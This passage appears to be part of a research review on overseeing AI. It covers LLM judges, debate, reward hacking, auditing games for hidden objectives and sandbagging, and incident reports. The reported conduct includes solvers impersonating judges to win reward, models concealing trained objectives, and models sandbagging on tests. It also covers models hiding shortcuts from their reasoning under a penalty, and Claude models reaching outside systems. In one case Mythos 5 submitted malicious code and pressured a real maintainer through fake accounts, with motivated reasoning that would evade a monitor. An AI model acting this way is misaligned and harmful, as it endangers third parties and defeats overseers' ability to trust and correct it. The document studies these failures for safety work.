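Developers often send a judge's criticism back to the model so that it can revise its work. Kumar and colleagues tried this with 1,080 responses to instructions about things like length and keywords, which a program can check. The responses initially met 84% of the requirements. After one revision guided by a judge that couldn't see the instructions, they met 70%. They met 87% when the model was told to revise without any criticism, and 88% when it was guided by a judge that could see the instructions.

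The uninformed judge's criticism led to about as many repairs as plain revision did (90 against 98), but the model also broke 331 requirements it had already met, compared with 56 under plain revision. In a smaller test, these losses grew with each further round.

A judge that can't see the instructions at all is an extreme case. When the judge could see the user's general request and lacked only the specific requirements, one round still caused a drop of 8 percentage points. The harm was less clear on factual questions, where the judge saw the question but not the source. Accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, close to the 74% measured after a revision without criticism.

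### References that contradict what a judge knows

Many automatic graders receive the correct answer along with the response. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow such a reference by replacing it with a wrong one. The judge had to mark a response correct if it agreed with the reference. For each question, the judge graded one response that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement, so a judge that followed its instructions would score 100% with either reference.

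Most of the 13 judges fell well short of that. The table gives the accuracy of five of them on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

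After the replacement, a judge that graded entirely from memory would score 0%, and one that rejected every response would score 50%. GPT-4o's score is consistent with usually rejecting false responses even when they matched the reference. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell especially sharply on these responses. Llama 3.3 scored below 50%, so it must also have accepted at least a quarter of the responses that contradicted its reference.

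GPT-5 barely changed, so the problem may be shrinking in newer models. The problem was hard to fix in GPT-4o by changing the prompt. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced the drop on these questions from 49 points to 34, but asking the model to reason step by step increased it to 66.

Judges departed from the reference most often on subjects they knew well. Famous names caused larger drops than obscure ones, and stable facts caused larger drops than facts that change quickly. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference answer with a judge's own wrong answer, the drop almost disappeared. They conclude that judges have trouble only when a reference contradicts their beliefs.

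On the questions in that last test, the original, correct reference was the one that contradicted the judge's belief, and judges graded about equally well with it. They apparently set aside mistaken beliefs more readily than correct ones, perhaps because they held the mistaken ones only weakly, like many of the people who gave wrong answers in Graham's surveys.

The replaced references were false, so a judge that ignored them broke its instructions but was right about the facts. The same behavior would do harm if the reference was correct and the judge was confident in a popular myth.

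### Planting a belief before a debate

Lee and colleagues worked with beliefs that the models already had. Carro and colleagues instead reused their debates about ten technologies and assigned beliefs to the models that judged them. Each judge received a system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) containing either the true or the false general statement about the technology, with an instruction to respond from that perspective. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each procedure. Each pair of figures comes from about 200 judgements.

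| Judge and procedure | Given the true belief | Given the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0 → 75.0 | 11.0 → 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

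Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 towards whichever belief it had received, and consultancy moved it away from that belief. The consultant argued for the truth in half of the sessions and for the falsehood in the other half, so a judge that tends to follow the consultant will drift towards 50% accuracy from either side. Overall accuracy under consultancy fell slightly, from 51.5% to 48%.

Neither of Claude's shifts after debate was statistically significant, so the table alone is weak evidence that debate strengthens its beliefs. But both shifts were significant when Claude read a debate on one question and then answered another about the same technology. Its accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with the true belief and fell from 14.6% to 5.6% with the false one. GPT-5.2 clearly showed the same pattern in ordinary debates.

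The results differ too much between models to support the general claim in the paper's title that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly overall, by 7 and 10 percentage points. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro started with the false belief, it was still wrong about 80% of the time after a debate.

Small open models generally did worse. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 44.7% to 13.5% with the false belief. These models also tended to pick the side presented first. With the true belief, Gemma 3 4B was right 95% of the time when the honest side came first and 29% when it came second. Claude did not show this order effect.

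Carro and colleagues also assembled panels of three copies of Claude, two with the false belief and one with the true one. A confidence-weighted vote was right 16.2% of the time before the debate and 15.2% afterwards, whereas comparable groups of people had improved by 25 points. Enlarging the panels to seven did not reliably improve accuracy, as expected mathematically when voters share an error. Discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while discussion among seven copies of Claude did not help. The mixed panels also had varied demographic profiles, so the variety of models may not explain the whole gain.

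### Conviction or obedience

Unlike Daniel, a model with a planted false belief would often have answered correctly without it. Before the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time with no planted belief and 13% of the time with one. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 93% to 6%.

The instructions for the final verdict then said the judge must take its previously stated belief into account and should not rely on general knowledge, but could change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept to the falsehood may therefore have been following instructions rather than resisting evidence. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found these instructions contradictory, and that the mixed results may partly reflect how judges handled the conflict.

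This explanation also fits the fall in Claude's average confidence, from 83 to 80, as it moved towards the false belief. A person whose conviction had hardened would probably have become more confident. However, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence rose in the same situation.

The researchers also tried to induce beliefs in the open models without stating them. They adjusted the models' internal activity to resemble that of a persona likely to hold false beliefs, such as someone afraid of flying. This alone produced the intended false answers only 34% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 37% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 75% and 55% when the system prompt stated the belief. Stating the belief seems to have accounted for most of the effect, although a fear of flying is only indirectly related to doubting that supersonic aircraft ever existed.

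A difference in prompts also weakens the comparison of debate with consultancy. In the prompts that the paper prints, only the debate version repeats the judge's earlier answer, which could have made judges more likely to keep it. This probably doesn't explain the drift towards planted beliefs, because the drift also appeared with the panel prompts, which did not repeat the earlier answer.

A stronger test would use falsehoods that a model holds without being instructed to. Researchers could train a falsehood into the model, or choose questions that it already answers wrongly with high confidence, and then ask it for a verdict with a neutral prompt.

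### Judges with a human profile

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the profiles of the people in their COVID-19 study, including age, education, politics and views on vaccines and masks. With these profiles, GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they didn't. The people themselves were right after 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a profile was right after 69.8%. Rahman and colleagues call the version without a profile "naive", but it still had whatever it learned about COVID-19 in training.

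Imitating the recruited people made the judge more accurate, which is odd because half of them were sceptics. The judge may not have adopted the beliefs described in its profiles. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges on 66% of verdicts with a profile and 68% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% and unrelated errors would agree about 61% of the time anyway.

The 78.5% figure shows that a model can judge these claims fairly well, but it is poor evidence that debate corrects a misinformed judge. GPT-4o wrote the arguments as well as judging them, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters.

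### Training against a weak judge

A judge's mistakes matter more when its verdicts are used as the reward in training, because the model can learn over thousands of attempts what the judge will accept. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an LLM judge supplies these rewards instead of human raters.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using eight judges in 12 combinations. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The judge accepted a growing share of answers to new problems in every combination for which Wang recorded this share. Yet average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and it collapsed under weak judges.

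| Judge of the smaller model | Accuracy, before → after | Answers the judge accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted some plainly wrong answers. One solution it accepted had the correct number of pictures drawn by each of three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

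Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The larger model improved by about 5 points, and the smaller one showed no clear gain but did not collapse. The judges' errors therefore explain the collapse, but not the smaller model's failure to improve.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end, with a correlation of −0.69. Under another theory, the gap in ability between the model and the judge matters most, and 12 combinations were too few to rule that out. The results fit the theory of learnable mistakes either way.

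### Adding a critic

A critic might point out the errors that such a judge misses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether adding a critic makes reward labels more accurate, but did not train a model on the labels. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its solution without a critic. The judge could see the whole problem in both conditions, so it lacked skill rather than information.

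The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. With the main prompts, it raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a measure that equally weights recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions, which is valuable in training because each such approval rewards an error.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference. It was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers check for both problems before relying on a critic, though five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Letting the two sides reply to each other produced no measurable improvement.

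In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went on to use debate to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution as the solver and argued that the solution was wrong as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

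Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers.

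The gain of 2 points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop. Some of the stability may have come from slower learning, since the debate runs had a learning rate a quarter as high and used only half of each batch for solving problems.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A critic still improved the judge's accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised it further, nearly to the level the stronger judge had reached with a critic alone. The stronger judge gained nothing from the solver's reply. More debate may therefore be most useful to judges who can't work out the answer themselves. The debates were poorly reasoned, however. The critic often invented quotations, and the solver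 replied with accusations in capital letters.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every exchange. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

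They also trained a critic with access to the correct verdicts and rewarded it for persuading the judge to reach them. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model readily learned to identify the correct verdicts itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from them. A false belief could make honest persuasion even harder, but none of these training experiments gave the judge one.

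## Red-teaming and audits: exercises and case reports

Raters and debate judges are given something to judge, but a red-teamer must first decide where to look. Suppose a chatbot adds chocolate to recipes because it learned that this earns high scores in training. A naive tester may never ask it for a recipe. A misinformed tester, who believes the company built it for a confectioner, may see chocolate in a curry and not consider it a fault. Another tester, sure that the fault lies in the chatbot's medical advice, could spend all week testing that advice, or stop at the first minor medical error.

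Hiring more testers helps when the testers are naive, because different people look in different places. If ten naive testers search independently and each has a 20% chance of finding a fault, at least one of them will find it 89% of the time. Ten testers who have read the same mistaken briefing may do little better than one, because the briefing can lead them all to miss the same fault.

### A model with a hidden objective

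In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another group investigates without knowing what the fault is. In a 2025 game, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used for RLHF and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

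The fourth team's failure looks like naivety, since the team lacked information that the others had. But only one team was in that position, so the game can't show how much of the failure was due to access rather than the team's skill or luck.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model in December from Llama 3.3 70B and published it for others to investigate. They trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then trained it to act on all but five of these biases, which they held back as a test. The model exploited those five as well, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

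In the last stage, they trained the model to hide this aim. Before that stage, when a user asked why an answer about photosynthesis ended with a documentary recommendation, the model attributed it to a bias in its training. Afterwards, it replied that such recommendations were useful to anyone interested in the subject. A tester who had noticed the right symptom could therefore have accepted a harmless explanation.

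An automated tester got almost no confessions from the final model, even when the tester had descriptions of the biases. Knowing what to ask about is not enough if the model's answers are the only evidence. Two indirect ways of questioning the model also failed almost completely, though they had exposed the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original model.

Sheshadri and colleagues had more success looking inside the model, where they found a pattern of activity that appeared both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the invented documents. However, in the original Llama model the pattern also appears in response to text about chemistry and machine learning, so an auditor might not have recognised its meaning. No human teams took part in the replication, so it doesn't retest the result that three of four teams succeeded.

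### Auditors who cleared the wrong model

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of auditors following wrong hypotheses. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A team of three or four people examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. To attract suspicion, the organisers had given two of the three honest models odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning.

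In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models briefly, which can bring out a hidden ability. The table shows the probability of sandbagging they assigned to each model.

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
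|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors were right only about Oak. They wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging on many tasks.

These auditors' probabilities had Brier scores of 0.63 after the first phase and 0.45 after the second, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every model 50%. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities. The auditors had a reason to, because under the rules they could win only by giving every sandbagging model at least 90%. But they also recommended Cedar firmly in writing.

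Yew was a copy of a small model that the auditors had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that only made it look larger. It therefore looked like a large model performing suspiciously badly, which shows how easily a reasonable inference can mislead. Cedar was harder to suspect because its mistakes resembled those of a genuinely weaker model.

The auditors also had better evidence than they used. Their probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to odd behavior in honest models, so the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to use them. Reading transcripts and trying prompts had mostly worked in a practice game with simpler models, which may have encouraged the auditors to depend on those methods again.

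In the second phase, training Cedar on a single correct demonstration sharply improved its performance. This strong evidence led the auditors to reverse their mistaken verdict, which weeks of argument over transcripts might not have done. They kept their verdict on Yew, which they had no time to train. Psychologists would not call this belief persistence, because nobody had told the auditors that their first verdicts were wrong.

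The auditors' judgement of Oak got worse. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and the auditors ran out of time to train it on those. Their suspicion about those exercises still fell from 75% to 45%, seemingly because reassuring results elsewhere made them less worried.

The game involved a single team and five models, too few to estimate how often auditors are wrong. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at most one of the five right 19% of the time. The sandbagging models were also made by people trying to fool the auditors, so they may have been harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident.

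Researchers have since extended these games. *AuditBench* provides models with different hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on the same faults. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tests audits of models' work rather than of the models themselves. Auditors examine the record of one research project without knowing whether the researcher sabotaged it, and they have trouble telling.

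### A search that missed an incident

A developer searching its own records may also not know where to look. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

Anthropic had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used an AI agent to find these transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident in them.

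The scan could only find incidents in the transcripts it covered. Until August, anyone who took its result as a complete count was mistaken, even if every transcript in the scan had been judged correctly. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside hacking tests. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

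### Reasoning that misleads the reader

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

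An overseer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that training had greatly improved the model. An overseer who couldn't see the reasoning would have been unaware of the shortcuts, but wouldn't have had this reason for false confidence. Google cites the run to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was an accident in one company's training, so it shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

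A different kind of misleading reasoning appeared in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. The first clue came from security staff, not from the model's reasoning. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how they noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems.

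During the attack, the model had described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation, without internet access, to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known the targets were real. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

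After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every observed replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. An auditor who had only interviewed the model would have formed a false belief about how it would behave.

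Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked even though they acknowledged the harm when asked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

The models' written reasoning was also unreliable. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the models often gave reasons that did not support their answers. Mythos 5, for instance, noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that an AI maintained the project. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so it was not evidence either way.

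Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every instance they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. It resembles confirmation bias in people who check a model's answers, but here the model produced the one-sided reading and an overseer could adopt it. They note that Anthropic's automated monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, would probably not have flagged a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. Their explanation also rests largely on what the models wrote, which may not reveal what caused the attacks.

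### Good results for different reasons

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also analysed the reasons models gave for not going through with it.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
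| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked difficult. An auditor who saw only the scores might trust both models equally and then give GPT-5.5 a task where an attack was easy.

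Even a model that says it is refusing because an attack is wrong may be refusing only because it suspects a test. In 2% of runs in these exercises, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Newer Claude models attacked much less often but suspected such a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

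UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The 2% figure for Mythos 5 may come from a different test, so the two figures don't measure how fast this suspicion grew.

Models can also suspect that their environment is fake, which might make them behave worse than they would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which they were. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in under 10%. Auditors therefore need to know what a model suspects as well as whether it is suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model has said that its environment is simulated, partly because Mythos 5 also said this when its target was real.

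### Evidence that outside reviewers don't see

Outside reviewers usually depend on the developer for their information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the argument using the company's internal version of the report.

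Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version who reserved judgement about the monitoring would have been naive, while one who assumed the published evidence was representative could have been misinformed, even if every statement in it was true.

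The reviewers relied solely on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. METR had much wider access for its later assessment of automated AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't show what the extra access changed.

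A reviewer can at least tell readers whether the missing information matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what is important. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards can't develop from such opaque judgement, because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control.

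### Assigning beliefs to testers at random

These cases are thin evidence about how false beliefs affect red-teaming. The hidden-objective and sandbagging games involved five teams in total, and the other cases are mostly companies' and institutes' accounts of their own mistakes. None of the exercises assigned beliefs to testers at random, so they can't show how many faults testers missed because of their beliefs and how many they missed because the faults were hard to find.

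A suitable experiment would give every tester a short briefing and the same models, some with a planted fault and some without. Testers would be randomly assigned to three equal groups. The first group's briefing would contain no hint about the fault, the second's would name the right area to search, and the third's would confidently name the wrong area. Before starting, all testers would estimate how likely a fault was in each area, which would show whether the false briefing had produced a firm belief.

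The researchers would then record where each tester searched, whether the symptom appeared on their screen, and how they interpreted it. They could then distinguish testers who never saw the symptom from those who saw it and dismissed it. The models without a fault would show whether false briefings also cause false alarms. Halfway through, the researchers could tell half of the misled testers that their briefing was wrong and see whether they changed where they searched.

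If 75% of unbriefed testers found the fault and a false briefing cut this to 50%, such an experiment would need about 58 testers in each of these two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 160 hours per tester, as much time as the whole sandbagging team had in its first phase, the testing would take more than 18,000 hours.

The experiment would be affordable if it used faults that one person could find in an afternoon, though it would be less like a real audit. Researchers could also use language models as the testers at low cost. But they would then have the same doubt that Carro and colleagues had about their judges, because a model that searches in the wrong place may only be following its briefing.

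## Trials of ways to correct or inform overseers

Researchers have tested remedies on people who check facts, classify images or assess offenders. Some trials gave people extra information, such as evidence or a warning, and others withheld information that might mislead them. A developer can also combine people's answers differently without changing what they know. Most participants were naive about the questions they judged, so the trials give better evidence on how to inform overseers than on how to correct misinformed ones.

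### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online whether single sentences from answers by Gemini models were accurate. More careful raters had already labelled the 1,918 sentences. The researchers also built an AI rater that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as a measure of confidence.

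Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among several people 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. When people decided those sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so it might work slightly less well on new ones.

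They then tested whether the AI could help people with the difficult sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. One group worked without the AI, and nine others each saw a different selection of its output. The table shows how accurate individual raters were in some of these groups.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
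| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the group with search results and quotations was significantly more accurate overall than the people who worked alone. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict improved more when the AI was right, but they repeated its mistakes when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance, and it happened even though on-screen notes warned raters that the AI's verdict could be incorrect.

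An explanation probably encourages over-reliance because it presents a finished argument that is easier to accept than to check. Quotations leave raters to reach their own conclusion, and a quotation can be useful even if the AI misread it. However, the researchers sorted sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right and did not check the quality of the quotations separately, so the result doesn't show that raters can resist misleading evidence.

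In a further round, raters saw only the search results and quotations, and enough people judged each sentence to allow a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from all the earlier rounds could take part.

A final round supports that explanation. Individuals working alone on the full set scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and 90.3% in combination with the AI. Quotations no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and raters who saw the AI's full output did significantly worse than those who saw none of it. With practice, raters had perhaps become good enough at finding evidence that the AI's searches added little, while its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. A company that tested an assistant on new raters and then kept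 using it for a year could get worse labels than if it had removed the assistant.

Passing uncertain cases to people also leaves the AI's more confident errors uncorrected. At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 of the 1,918 sentences had the wrong label. The reported accuracies imply that the AI labeled about 125 of these without human review, so better help for raters could not have corrected them.

### Warning people about AI errors

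A warning takes far fewer resources than an assistant that searches for evidence. Vicente and Matute found in 2023 that people keep making an AI's errors after it is switched off. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), they tested whether warnings could prevent this. They again taught people a rule for classifying images of tissue and gave them an AI that was wrong on every image with a particular mixture of cells. The table shows how often people misclassified those images. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two similar subgroups.

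| Group | First phase | Second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told that 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told that 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
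| Experiment 3: general warning, but never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of stating the same fact. Students who read that 20% of the advice was wrong made the fewest errors, but they made significantly fewer than the uninformed group only in the second half of the assisted phase. They did not differ significantly from students who read that 80% was correct. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error, which is sensible, but the experiment doesn't establish that this wording works better.

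The second experiment tested a more general message, that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read it made significantly fewer errors across the whole task. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who never received AI advice. The warning made little difference while people were receiving the advice. After the advice stopped, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the group who never received it, and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence that the warning protected people is weaker than it first appears.

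In all three experiments, people warned of the risk of error did better than people told nothing, by 3 to 16 percentage points while working with the AI and by 9 to 14 points afterwards. Warnings therefore probably help, but by an unpredictable amount. They made no clear difference to how people classified ambiguous images that the AI had never labelled, so people may still have picked up some of the AI's bias.

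Participants could have ignored the AI and applied the rule. A rater like Ruth has no such rule, so if she is warned that 20% of an AI's verdicts are wrong, she still doesn't know which ones to reject. If she rejected a fifth of the verdicts at random on questions with two options, her accuracy would fall from 80% to 68%, because most of the verdicts she rejected would be correct. Daniel might use the same warning to justify dismissing a verdict that contradicts him. Vicente and Matute didn't test either situation.

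Knowing the overall error rate didn't protect people from copying errors. The students who had read nothing about accuracy copied more of the errors than the other groups, even though they estimated afterwards that 22% of the advice had been wrong, close to the true figure of about 17%.

### Teaching how falsehoods persuade

A briefing can give an overseer more specific things to look for than a general warning. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They sorted the tactics into 13 groups, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, and found that conspiracy theories, fear and fabricated information often appeared together.

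Their full briefing described these patterns and included a reminder that persuasive techniques don't make a claim false. They tested it on 240 false claims written by GPT-4o and 40 true ones about the same recent events. Evaluators rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7, and the main measure was the difference between the average ratings for true and false claims.

The first tests used simulated evaluators. GPT-4o-mini played 50 American adults, using profiles built from real people's survey answers. The full briefing widened the gap from 0.77 points to 2.06, and a description of the tactics without the reminder widened it to 1.61. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was tested on claims about which it reported no factual knowledge. The full briefing widened its gap from 0.88 to 1.96. Without the reminder, the gap narrowed to 0.44 because the model became more suspicious of true claims.

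These gains may partly reflect differences in writing style, since one model wrote all the false claims and the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. In a separate simulation, the same knowledge of tactics helped GPT-4o write falsehoods that simulated evaluators found more believable, but briefing the evaluators more than offset the effect.

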